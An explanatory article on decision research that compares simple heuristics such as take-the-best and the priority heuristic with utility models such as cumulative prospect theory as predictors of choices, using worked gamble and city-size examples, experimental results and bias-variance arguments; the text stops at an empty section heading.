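# Simple heuristics versus utility models as predictors of what decision makers choose

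## What it means to predict a decision maker

Much of decision research consists of building models that predict how people and other agents choose among options, such as which of two lotteries a student takes, which camera a shopper buys or which move a player makes in a game. Researchers now also apply these models to language models and to reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn from reward. A utility model gives each option one number and assumes that the agent chooses the option with the larger number, or chooses it more often. A heuristic, the competing kind of model, is an explicit decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Since the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators have studied what they call fast-and-frugal heuristics, and they argue that these rules often predict new cases better than more elaborate models do. Judging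 that claim requires knowing how each kind of model turns a problem into a predicted choice, and what counts as a good prediction.

### Options as numbers

The oldest utility model, expected value, came out of letters about games of chance that the mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in 1654. To calculate it, you multiply each amount of money by its probability and add the products.

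EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 (otherwise nothing) and 3,000 for certain. The gamble has an expected value of 0.80 × 4,000 = 3,200, so anyone who maximizes expected value would choose the gamble. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, report that 80% of participants took the 3,000.

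Daniel Bernoulli had proposed a fix in 1738 that covers this case. An extra thousand means less to someone who already has three thousand than to someone who has none, so he replaced each amount with its utility, which rises more and more slowly as the amount grows.

EU = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)

If 4,000 is worth 100 units to someone and 3,000 is worth 85, the gamble scores 80, the sure sum scores 85, and the model now matches the majority. Expected utility theory does not supply these values, but it does restrict which choices are consistent with each other. If both probabilities are cut to a quarter of their original size, a person who took the sure 3,000 must still prefer the 3,000 option, because a 25% chance of 85 units (21.25) beats a 20% chance of 100 units (20). Yet 65% of participants offered that pair chose the 4,000 option, so no single utility function yields both majorities.

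Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered cumulative prospect theory (CPT) as an account of such patterns. CPT keeps Bernoulli's multiplying and adding but changes what goes into it. The modeller counts gains and losses from a reference point instead of total wealth, and passes them through a value function:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

Exponents below 1 flatten the curve as amounts grow, and a λ above 1 makes a loss weigh more than a gain of the same size. A weighting function then takes the place of the plain probability:

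w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The same function applies to losses, with δ in place of γ. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters for 25 graduate students who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts. The medians were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these values, the function raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones.

Under CPT, the 4,000 prize has a value of 4,000^0.88, or about 1,478. The weight of its 80% chance is 0.80^0.61 / (0.80^0.61 + 0.20^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.873 / 1.437 = 0.6074, so the gamble is worth 0.6074 × 1,478, or about 898. The sure 3,000 has a weight of 1 and a value of 3,000^0.88, or about 1,148, so CPT predicts the sure sum. The curve of the value function alone would not produce this prediction, because with the plain probability of 0.80 the gamble would be worth 1,183.

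| Option | Expected value | CPT value | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 | 898 | 20% |
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 1,148 | 80% |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 | 386 | 65% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | 334 | 35% |

The weighting function accounts for the reversal in the lower half of the table. Reducing a probability by a fifth cuts its weight by 39% when the change is from certainty to 80%, but by only about 10% when it is from 25% to 20%.

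"Cumulative" refers to how the model weights gambles with several outcomes. It ranks the outcomes and gives each one only the weight that it adds to the more extreme ones. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a player rolls a die, winning that many dollars if the number is even and losing that many if it is odd. The 6 receives w(1/6), the 4 receives w(1/3) − w(1/6), and the 2 receives w(1/2) − w(1/3); the losses of 5, 3 and 1 follow the same pattern. The game pays 50 cents on average, but with the median parameters the weighted values of the gains add up to about 1.64 and those of the losses to about −3.08, so CPT predicts that people will decline to play.

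Such values rank the options, but people who meet the same problem twice do not always answer alike. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the cash values that students put on the same gamble in successive sessions correlated at only 0.55 on average. A modeller therefore adds a choice rule, which turns a difference in value into a probability. The usual one is softmax, also known as the logit rule:

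P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(V(A) − V(B))))

The parameter θ measures how sensitive the agent is to differences in rating. At zero the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and at large values it almost always takes the better-rated one. In the table, the sure 3,000 leads by 250 points, and a θ of 0.00555 reproduces the observed 80% share, assuming every member of the group has the same probability of choosing it. In the other pair, the 4,000 leads by 52 points, and the same θ predicts 57%. The actual share was 65%. In this small out-of-sample test, the model fitted to one choice predicted the direction of the other correctly but underestimated the share by eight points.

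### Rules with a stopping point

A fast-and-frugal heuristic reaches a decision without calculating an overall score. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, describe it by three building blocks: a search rule for where to look and in what order, a stopping rule, and a decision rule. Satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s, is an early example. Someone looking for a house sets an aspiration level, visits houses as they come up, stops at the first one that meets it and buys it, without considering how it compares with the houses still to come. The heuristics at the centre of the later debate have the same building blocks. Take-the-best chooses between two objects using the first cue that distinguishes them, tallying counts the cues in favour of each object, and the priority heuristic compares gambles on one attribute at a time.

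Weighted sums are compensatory, meaning a strong point can make up for a weak one. For example, a large enough prize can offset a low probability. A shopper who compares cameras on price, and considers picture quality only when the prices are equal, is following a lexicographic rule. This rule is noncompensatory because better picture quality can't make up for a higher price.

Choices alone may not reveal which kind of rule produced them. Suppose a buyer scores each camera on five yes-or-no features, gives the features weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and adds up the results. Each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones, so when two cameras are compared, the one that wins on the first feature where they differ always gets the higher total. Martignon and Hoffrage proved in 2002, as Wang and colleagues note, that a linear model with weights of this kind makes the same inferences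 as take-the-best, which decides on the first feature that differs. An observer who saw only the purchases could not tell this buyer from one who used take-the-best.

The literature separates as-if models from process models. An as-if model treats people as if they had done a calculation, without implying that they did, whereas a process model is also meant to describe the steps they take. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) illustrate the difference in *Homo Heuristicus* with a baseball player running to catch a ball. The player behaves as if solving differential equations for the ball's path, but experiments suggest a simpler method. When the ball is already high, a player can fix their gaze on it and adjust their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This brings the player to the landing point without estimating where it is. Both descriptions predict that the player ends up in the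 same place, but they differ on what the player knows while running, because only someone who had solved the equations could point to the landing place in advance.

Researchers disagree about which models describe how people actually decide and which are only as-if models. Brandstätter and colleagues observe that many theorists read modified utility theories as as-if models because of the complex computations involved. In *As-if behavioral economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) criticise behavioural economics as a whole for adding parameters to fit outcomes instead of specifying realistic processes. *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (2024) argues that heuristic models are also as-if models, because their mechanisms are too demanding for actual people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously. This objection does not affect how well a heuristic predicts choices. It applies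 to a process model's further claims about which information people look up, in what order and for how long, which can be false even when every predicted choice is correct.

### Fitting and predicting

Fitting a model means setting its parameters so that it reproduces choices already on record, while predicting, as used here, means forecasting choices that were not used to set the parameters. Researchers usually simulate prediction by cross-validation, estimating the parameters on one part of the data and testing the model on the rest.

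A biased forecast can be more accurate than an unbiased one when data are scarce. Suppose a person takes the safe option in 60% of choices in the long run. Ann forecasts 50% for everybody and collects no data. Ben watches the person for a while and forecasts the share of safe choices he has seen. Ann's forecast has a bias, or systematic error, of 10 percentage points, so its squared error is always 0.1² = 0.01. Ben's forecast has no bias, because it would average 60% over many samples, but it varies from sample to sample. Because of this variance, his squared error after five choices averages 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.048, nearly five times Ann's. The variance shrinks as Ben watches more choices. The two forecasters tie at 24 choices, and beyond that Ben is more accurate on average.

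The general formula, as Wang and colleagues give it, is

total error = bias² + variance + irreducible error,

where the last term is the randomness in the next choice itself, which no model removes. Models with more free parameters tend to have less bias and more variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton show the effect with London's daily temperatures in the year 2000. They drew samples of 30 days and fitted polynomials to them, curves that can bend more often the higher their degree. The more flexible the curve, the better it fitted the sample, without exception. On new days the error fell and then rose again, and the curve of degree 4 predicted best. The more flexible curves had overfitted, treating accidents of the 30 days as part of the seasonal pattern. In a companion example with a known true curve of degree 3, a curve of degree 2, which cannot take the right shape, still predicted better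 than one of degree 10, which can.

CPT has five adjustable parameters and softmax adds a sixth, while a heuristic with preset thresholds may have none. Comparing the models only on fit therefore tends to favour CPT. In a comparison on new choices, the result depends partly on how many choices the modeller has for estimating the six parameters. Tversky and Kahneman, who developed CPT, called the estimation of so complex a model "problematic". They warned that a test of the theory is hard to separate from a test of the chosen formulas, and they put more weight on the qualitative pattern in their data than on measures of fit.

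### Solving a task and predicting an agent

"Prediction" in this literature can also mean predicting either a fact about the world or a person's choice, and writers often switch between the two. The first study of take-the-best, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein in 1996, was a computer simulation that measured how often the rule and its rivals correctly identified which of two German cities had the larger population. It did not test predictions of anyone's behaviour. Testing a prediction of which city a particular student will name requires that student's answers.

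A rule that usually picks the correct answer may still be a poor predictor of what a person chooses. Suppose a rule names the larger city in 75 pairs out of 100 and a student does so in 70. If the student also gets wrong every pair that the rule gets wrong, the two agree on 95 pairs. If they never get the same pair wrong, they agree on 45, fewer than the 50 expected from coin flips.

Bias and variance matter both when a mind predicts the world and when a researcher predicts a person's choices. In Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument, the mind is the learner. It sees few examples of the world, so a biased, simple rule may serve it better than a flexible one. In a contest between CPT and a heuristic, the learner is the researcher, who sees few choices by each person. The argument about the mind gives a reason to suspect that people use simple rules, provided that evolution or experience has suited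 their rules to their surroundings, but whether people do use them remains an open question. With gambles, the question of how well a rule predicts the world mostly doesn't arise, because a preference for a sure 3,000 is a matter of taste and there is no correct answer to score it against.

The choice between the two kinds of model also depends on what the modeller wants it for. If the modeller needs only an accurate forecast and has thousands of choices from one population, a flexible utility model carries little risk of overfitting. With a dozen choices per person, a fixed rule is safer. It is less clear which kind is better for new situations. A fitted CPT model assigns a value to any gamble with stated amounts and probabilities, including types absent from the data, but its parameters may not carry over. The priority heuristic has no parameters to re-estimate, but Brandstätter and colleagues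 restrict it to difficult choices, excluding pairs in which one gamble dominates the other or the expected values are strikingly different. If the aim is to change behaviour, the process by which people choose matters most. A camera maker can make up for a high price with better pictures if customers weigh everything, but not if they decide on price before considering picture quality, even if a weighted sum fitted last year's sales well.

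## The case for simple heuristics

The research programme on fast-and-frugal heuristics grew out of Herbert Simon's objection to theories that credit people with unlimited time, knowledge and computing power. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the mind's computational abilities as the other, because both are needed to explain it. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) complained that psychologists had studied the mind almost exclusively and neglected the structure of the task. They also criticized psychologists for dismissing simple rules that broke the norms of classical rationality without checking how often those rules gave the right answer. Over the next few years the ABC Research Group, a team around Gigerenzer, built and tested many such rules, which Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) summarized.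 The group judges a heuristic by its ecological rationality, or how well it fits the structure of the environment in which people use it.

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that beyond a certain point extra information makes judgments worse, even when the information is free. This is a stronger claim than the usual defence of heuristics, which is that they save effort but lose some accuracy. They cite retail managers who treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. This rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model that used more information about each one. They also cite a comparison of ways to divide money among investment funds. None of the fourteen optimizing models tested, each fitted to ten years of stock data, consistently earned better returns than splitting the money equally.

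Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) explain the predictive success of simple heuristics in terms of variance. They call the habit of worrying about a model's bias while neglecting its variance the "bias bias". They note that the nine-month rule probably has a high bias but has only one parameter to estimate. They list testing a single model without rivals and designing models for low or zero bias among the habit's symptoms.

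In the programme's more recent statement, Wang and colleagues contrast the idea of a mental toolbox with theories that apply one tool to everything, such as expected utility maximization. They also count choices between monetary gambles among the "toy" problems that lack many facets of real ones. Accordingly, the programme's strongest evidence concerns inferences, which have a correct answer, rather than preferences.

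### Two rules, one pair of cities

Take-the-best is a rule for inferring which of two objects scores higher on something, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It uses cues, which are facts that go along with the answer. A cue's validity is the share of correct inferences among the pairs in which the cue favours one object:

v = C / (C + W)

where C counts the correct inferences and W the wrong ones. Gigerenzer and Goldstein took the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and looked at every pair in which only one city had a football team in the top league. The city with the team was the larger one in 87% of those pairs, so the cue has a validity of 0.87.

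In one worked example, a person has heard of two cities, a and b, and knows some facts about each. A "yes" for a fact means that the city has the feature that goes with a larger population.

| What the person knows | Validity | City a | City b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard of the city | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| Cue 1 | 0.90 | yes | no |
| Cue 2 | 0.80 | unknown | yes |
| Cue 3 | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Cue 4 | 0.60 | unknown | no |
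| Cue 5 | 0.51 | unknown | unknown |

A person using take-the-best first checks whether they recognise each city. If they recognised only one, they would choose it and stop. They recognise both, so they move to the most valid cue. Cue 1 favours a, so they stop and answer a, having consulted four entries of the table.

Tallying uses the whole table but ignores the validities. City a has two yeses and city b has three, so the answer is b. Weighting each yes by its validity gives the same answer, since a scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and b scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3. Subtracting the validity of each no changes the answer to a, which then scores 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0 against 2.3 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.8 for b. Without the weights, yeses minus noes is 1 for each city, and the person has to guess. These models all add up the evidence, but they give different answers for this pair.

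Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran these rules on all 3,403 pairs of the German cities, using nine real cues and simulated people who varied in how much they knew about Germany. Averaged over all states of knowledge, take-the-best and weighted tallying were each right 65.8% of the time, multiple regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best needed an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible cue values. The two sums that subtracted each "no" were right about 62% of the time. They did worse because they sometimes favoured a city the person had never heard of, not because they used too much information. When the researchers made them follow recognition first, the gap disappeared.

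The regression used the actual populations of all 83 cities to set its weights and then answered questions about those same cities, so the contest did not test prediction of new cases.

### Twenty data sets

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the missing test in 1999. They used 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a textbook on applied regression, where one would expect regression to do well. Every task was a comparison of two objects, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to part of the data, estimating weights for regression and the order of cues for take-the-best, and then scored it on objects outside that part. Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages. Dawes's rule is a form of tallying that subtracts the number of cues against an object from the number for it, and the minimalist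 rule works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order.

| Method | Correct on known data | Correct on new data | Cues used, of 7.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Dawes's rule | 73% | 69% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% | 7.7 |
| Minimalist | 69% | 65% | 2.2 |

Regression ranked first in accuracy on the data used to fit it but third on new data, where its accuracy fell by nine points and that of the other methods fell by four. The minimalist rule ranked last even though it used the fewest cues. Ignoring information is therefore not enough to make a rule accurate, and the advantage of take-the-best depends on starting with a good cue.

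Margins varied widely between data sets. Collins reports in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings* that on the school dropout data, regression's accuracy fell from 72% to 54% on new data, barely better than chance, while take-the-best's fell from 65% to 60%. The methods nearly tied on the German cities. In *Reproducing Results*, Whitmore (2021), who led the original study as Jean Czerlinski, repeatedly fitted them to half of the cities and tested them on the other half. Take-the-best got 71.0% right, regression 70.8% and the equal-weight rule 70.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to the amount of data. With few objects per cue, regression estimates its weights badly, but with enough objects it overtakes take-the-best.

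Linear regression is relatively easy to beat by machine-learning standards. Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network, two methods that match new cases to stored examples, and a decision-tree program, all on the city task. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the training sample contained at most 40% of the cities, but lost on larger samples. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton object that the test set included the cities used for training, which favours methods that memorize. When Brighton repeated the comparison on unseen cities only, take-the-best led at every sample size, and he found the same pattern in most of the 20 data sets. A later Bayesian reanalysis examined whether giving the remaining cues a little weight would work better than ignoring them.

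### When one reason is enough

Take-the-best can stop early and still make the same choice as weighing all the cues if each cue's weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, as with the camera buyer's weights. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition because 2 + 1 is less than 4. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the last two cues can add up to 5 and reverse the decision. This happened with the two cities, where weighted tallying chose b because the validities of cues 2 and 3 add up to 1.5, against 0.9 for cue 1.

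Even with cue weights such as 4, 3 and 2, a simple heuristic and a weighted model may choose the same option in most pairs. They agree, for example, when A is better than B on at least one cue and worse on none (dominance), because any sensible way of combining the cues then favours A.

Cumulative dominance covers more pairs. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for an object's values on the three cues, in order of weight. The weighted sum can be rearranged:

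w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ = (w₁ − w₂)x₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(x₁ + x₂) + w₃(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

The terms on the right are running totals of the cue values, and the numbers that multiply them are never negative because the weights fall from left to right. So if A's running totals are never below B's, A's score cannot be lower, whatever the exact weights. For example, if A has only the first feature and B only the second, A's running totals are 1, 1, 1 and B's are 0, 1, 1. A wins with weights of 4, 3 and 2, and with any other decreasing weights. If B also has the third feature, its last total is 2, which is above A's, so A is no longer guaranteed to win.

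In 2013, Özgür Şimşek measured how often at least one of these three conditions holds in 51 natural data sets. Wang and colleagues report that in the median data set, at least one held for 90% of the pairs. When Şimşek reduced every cue to high or low by splitting it at its median, the figure rose to 97%. In most comparisons, then, take-the-best gives the same answer as a linear model that ranks the cues in the same order.

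This result explains much of take-the-best's accuracy. It also means that a person's choices on most pairs don't reveal which rule they use. Experimenters therefore have to deliberately choose the remaining pairs, like cities a and b, on which the models predict different choices.

The three conditions concern bias, and a rule without bias can still predict poorly because of variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that re-evaluates the remaining cues each time a cue fails to decide. They used two artificial environments in which take-the-best had no bias, so variance determined which version predicted better. The greedy version did better when the cues were unrelated to each other and their importance fell off steeply, which is the textbook case for take-the-best. Take-the-best did better when every cue was as strongly correlated with the answer as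 it could be.

According to Wang and colleagues, take-the-best does relatively well in natural data sets when the cues carry overlapping information and differ widely in quality. When the cues are about equally good, stopping only after two of them favour the same object tends to work better. Tallying compares well with regression when the outcome is hard to predict, there are no more than about ten objects per cue, and the cues are correlated.

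### Trees for yes-or-no decisions

Fast-and-frugal trees apply one-reason decision making to classification. A tree is a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions. Each question has one answer that ends the process, except the last, where both answers do. Lee Green and David Mehr designed one in 1997 for doctors deciding whether a patient with a suspected heart attack needed the coronary care unit. Patients with a certain change in their electrocardiogram go there at once. Of the rest, those whose main complaint is not chest pain go to a regular bed, and those whose main complaint is chest pain go to coronary care if they have any one of five further factors. Green and Mehr reported that the tree predicted actual heart attacks better than both the doctors' own judgment and a logistic regression.

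The order of the exits determines which mistakes the tree makes. A tree whose first question can send patients to coronary care misses fewer heart attacks but raises more false alarms than one whose first question can send them away. Models from signal detection theory calculate the best trade-off between these two errors. Shenghua Luan and colleagues showed in simulations that a tree with suitable exits could outperform these models when the models had fewer than about 500 cases to learn from.

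The heart tree is advice to doctors. In 2003, Mandeep Dhami used the same form to describe how magistrates in London courts decided whether to release defendants on bail. In her tree, magistrates grant bail only if they check three cues and find none negative. The tree is right if it matches the magistrates' decisions, regardless of how often defendants go on to offend.

### Do people use the rules?

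In 1996 Gigerenzer and Goldstein provisionally assumed that take-the-best describes how people make decisions. The rule's accuracy only weakly supports that assumption, because several methods in the simulations scored within a point or two of each other, which gives people little reason to choose one over another for its accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this "flat maximum" and suggest that people may then prefer the simpler strategy, but add that researchers have not yet examined whether they do.

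The strongest direct evidence for take-the-best is for its first step, choosing the option one recognizes. In Goldstein and Gigerenzer's experiments on city sizes, this rule predicted between 90% and 100% of individual participants' choices, even after they had learned facts suggesting that the city they recognized was not the larger one.

Tests of the whole rule gave lower figures. In 2000, Arndt Bröder published four experiments with 210 participants, in which he compared each person's inferences with those of several strategies. The first experiment showed that not everybody uses take-the-best. He classified up to 28% of participants as users of the rule in the second experiment, and 53% in the third. The fourth indicated that people move towards the rule when they have to pay for information.

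In 2003, Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks tested take-the-best more strictly, by recording what people looked up as well as what they chose. Participants bought pieces of information before choosing between two companies' shares. Most were frugal, but only a third fully followed the heuristic's search, stopping and decision rules, and many bought more information than the stopping rule allows. Someone who buys two further cues but still follows the first makes the same choice as a user of take-the-best, so researchers cannot distinguish the two from choices alone. The extra searching hardly matters for forecasting choices, but it is a serious failure for take-the-best as a model of the decision process.

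Time has a similar effect to money. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage found that a lexicographic rule best predicted people's inferences when time was short, but a weighted sum did better when they had plenty of time. Experience may matter too. In 2009, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami asked burglars, police officers and graduate students which of two houses was more likely to be burgled. Take-the-best was the better description of the burglars' and police officers' choices, while a weighted sum better described the students' choices.

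The shares of 28%, 33% and 53% come from different tasks and different standards of classification, so they cannot be combined into one estimate of how common take-the-best is. But they do rule out using it to forecast everyone. A forecaster who applied it to all of Newell's participants would be wrong about the steps two out of three of them followed, but would still predict many of the choices correctly. Researchers in the programme reply that people have several rules and match them to the situation, which the effects of cost and time support. That explanation needs an account of how people choose among their rules, one that identifies the rule before the choices are observed.

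Take-the-best also requires a person to know which cue is best. To work out the validity of the football cue from scratch, someone would need to know the populations of many cities, and with that knowledge they would rarely need the cue. Wang and colleagues expect that people mostly learn such things, including the order of the cues, from others, but they say that how this happens remains to be investigated.

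## The case for utility models

In the share-buying experiment, most participants departed from the steps of take-the-best, which counts against it as a process model. Utility models rarely face this problem because economists usually treat them as "as-if" models, meant to predict choices rather than describe how people make them. Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this practice in a 1953 essay. He argued that you can predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges every angle accurately by eye and calculates at lightning speed. Players don't do this, but they wouldn't be experts if they couldn't somehow reach nearly the same result.

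### Judging a model by its predictions

Friedman applied the same reasoning to firms. A firm may set its prices by habit or by chance, but firms whose habits happen to maximize profit grow, while the others shrink or close. This selection gives economists a reason to expect that assuming firms maximize profit will yield good predictions. It does not apply to a student choosing between 3,000 for certain and a gamble for 4,000, because students who choose badly remain students. Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017), in *How the twain can meet*, note that Friedman wanted to capture the behaviour of economic institutions, not individuals.

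Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage defended expected utility theory in 1948 as an account of individual gambling and insurance. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes their answer to readers who doubt that people consult "a wiggly utility curve" before they gamble. They replied that people only choose as if they had compared expected utilities, and that the only possible test of the theory is whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand.

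Friedman held that critics cannot reject a theory for its unrealistic assumptions unless they have another that predicts better over at least as wide a range of cases. Researchers who propose heuristics as predictors accept that test. Utility theorists, in turn, have to find out where their theory works, because a theory can predict well in some cases and badly in others. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, gives nearly the right time for a ball dropped from a roof but a badly wrong one for a feather.

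### From consistent choices to numbers

Representation theorems show that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, those choices maximize some utility function, even if the person never calculates it. With a few options and no risk, the proof is short. Suppose a shopper has a preference between any two of five cameras, and her preferences are transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If each camera is assigned the number of other cameras she prefers it to, the camera she prefers in any pair has the larger number.

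To cover gambles, utility theory needs two more axioms, which Starmer sets out. Continuity requires that for any best, middle and worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Modellers use this to assign utility values. If someone is indifferent between 3,000 for certain and an 85% chance of 4,000, and the modeller sets the utility of 4,000 at 100 and that of nothing at 0, then 3,000 has a utility of 85. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged. The economist Paul Samuelson defended it in 1952 by arguing that if a coin landing tails brings the same result whichever option you take, you can ignore tails when choosing.

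Independence lets a modeller replace an outcome in a gamble with something equally good, which is why expected utility theory can multiply utilities by probabilities. The majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's two problems violate this axiom, which CPT does not assume. Dividing both probabilities by four is the same as mixing each option with a 75% chance of nothing, so under independence most people should still have preferred the 3,000.

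Friedman and Savage argued in 1952 that the appeal of the axioms was indirect evidence for the theory, because few people would deliberately violate them. Starmer objects that people can accept a principle without following it, so the argument needs some proof that acceptance leads to compliance. The theorems also don't show how people make their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the derived utilities need not be the agent's actual desires, and that a different formula might match her psychology better. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, deny that the theorems can even justify maximizing expected utility as a rule of rationality. A forecaster can accept these objections and still use the derived utilities to summarize consistent choices.

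### What a utility model rules out

Any record of choices fits some utility function. The modeller can assign 1 to what the person chose on each occasion and 0 to everything else. Even a shopper who prefers camera A to B, B to C and C to A maximizes such a function, provided that "A when B is the alternative" and "A when C is the alternative" count as different goods. This function reproduces every past choice but does not predict the next one.

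A utility model becomes testable when the modeller restricts it. If each camera has one fixed value, a shopper cannot choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Nor can she pick A when the shop sells only A and B, then switch to B when C appears, though she may switch to C. These restrictions apply only to cameras she has already ranked. To predict where a new camera will rank, the modeller can use a simple formula that calculates value from features such as price and picture quality.

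Testing such restrictions requires several choices by the same person. As Starmer points out, a test of transitivity needs her preferences between A and B, B and C, and A and C, and people seldom face all three choices in everyday life. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers violate transitivity, so someone who answered by flipping a coin would pass the test three times out of four.

Some heuristics lead to choices that no utility function can reproduce. Suppose a shopper buys the cheaper of two cameras unless their prices differ by less than 10, in which case she buys the one that takes better pictures. Camera A costs 100, B costs 108 and C costs 116, and the more expensive cameras take better pictures. She prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C, so no fixed values can explain her choices. With other heuristics, a person can follow the heuristic and maximize a utility function at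 the same time. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) showed in *A million answers to twenty questions* that choosing by going through a checklist of desirable properties one after another is nearly equivalent to maximizing utility. Twenty yes-or-no properties separate 2²⁰, or about a million, kinds of option, so a short checklist can produce a very fine ranking.

### Forecasting a change

Utility models can predict how much behaviour will change when the terms of a choice change. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and the softmax sensitivity of 0.00555 that reproduced the 20% share for the 4,000 gamble, CPT gives these forecasts as the prize rises and the alternative stays at 3,000 for certain:

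| Prize, at an 80% chance | CPT value of the gamble | Predicted share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 898 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 1,093 | 42% |
| 6,000 | 1,283 | 68% |

The model predicts an even split at a prize of about 5,290. The priority heuristic first compares the minimum outcomes, here 0 and 3,000, and stops if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. They do in every row, so it predicts the sure 3,000 each time. An experimenter could raise the prize to find out which forecast is closer.

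CPT can also use the same formula to value a kind of gamble absent from the data used to fit it, such as a lottery with five prizes. The priority heuristic needs an additional step for gambles with more than two outcomes. CPT's parameters also allow researchers to compare people. Pachur and colleagues cite work by Helga Fehr-Duda and others concluding that women tend to be less sensitive than men to differences in probability. Comparing people and forecasting choices with new prizes both assume that a person's parameters stay the same when the problems change.

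### Fitting prospect theory to heuristics

Pachur and colleagues examined what parameter values CPT yields when it is fitted to choices generated by a heuristic. They took 180 pairs of two-outcome gambles with similar expected values. A third of the pairs had only gains, a third had only losses, and a third had both. They worked out which gamble each of five heuristics predicts in every pair, then fitted CPT to those choices as if a person had made them.

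Minimax chooses the gamble with the better worst outcome, and maximax chooses the one with the better best outcome. Both ignore probabilities. The priority heuristic uses probabilities only if the minimum outcomes are close. The least-likely heuristic chooses the gamble whose worst outcome is less probable, and the most-likely heuristic chooses the one whose most probable outcome is better.

The fitted version of CPT had two weighting parameters. Sensitivity (γ) runs from 0 to 1, and near 0 the weights barely change with probability. Elevation (δ) raises or lowers the whole curve, with one value for gains and another for losses. High elevation means risk seeking for gains and risk aversion for losses. The exponent α shows how much differences in amounts matter.

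| Heuristic | Sensitivity γ | Elevation, gains | Elevation, losses | Exponent α | Loss aversion λ | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.11 | 0.04 | 4.77 | 0.93 | 2.48 | 91% |
| Maximax | 0.10 | 4.76 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 3.19 | 95% |
| Priority heuristic | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 73% |
| Least-likely | 0.90 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 0.04 | 3.53 | 63% |
| Most-likely | 0.96 | 1.72 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 59% |

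The minimax row shows how a weighted sum can imitate a rule that ignores most of the information. With γ at 0.11 and elevation at 0.04, raising the probability of the larger gain from 10% to 90% raises its weight only from about 0.03 to about 0.05, so the smaller gain gets at least 95% of the weight throughout that range. For maximax, the same calculation gives the larger gain a weight between 0.79 and 0.86. The least-likely heuristic uses only probabilities, and CPT reproduces this with a nearly flat value function. At an exponent of 0.04, a gain of 100 is worth 1.20 and a gain of 10 is worth 1.10.

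The loss aversion parameter, λ, is less informative. Maximax gives no special weight to losses, yet its λ of 3.19 is higher than the 2.48 of minimax, which always depends on the worst outcome. A researcher who looked only at λ would conclude that the maximax user was more loss averse. The two rules differ in their elevations instead.

CPT matched minimax and maximax best because it weights outcomes by rank, and each of these rules always decides on the same rank. The most-likely heuristic decides sometimes on the better outcome and sometimes on the worse, and CPT matched 59% of its choices, not far above the 50% expected from coin flips. Pachur and colleagues then used gambles in which large amounts were rare, as they often are outside the laboratory. The most probable outcome was now always the smaller amount, and the match rose to 95%. CPT's elevation for gains fell from 1.72 to 0.27, so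 the same heuristic looked risk averse where it had not before.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2013), in *How Does Prospect Theory Reflect Heuristics’ Probability Sensitivity in Risky Choice?*, had already found such a shift with the priority heuristic. They built three sets of gambles in which the heuristic decided on probabilities in 25%, 50% and 75% of cases. The fitted γ, which measures sensitivity to probability, was 0.32, 0.50 and 1.00 respectively. Someone who used this rule throughout would seem to become much more sensitive to probability. A forecaster who estimated γ on the first set would make wrong predictions for the third, even though the person's rule had not changed.

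### Reading heuristics in people's choices

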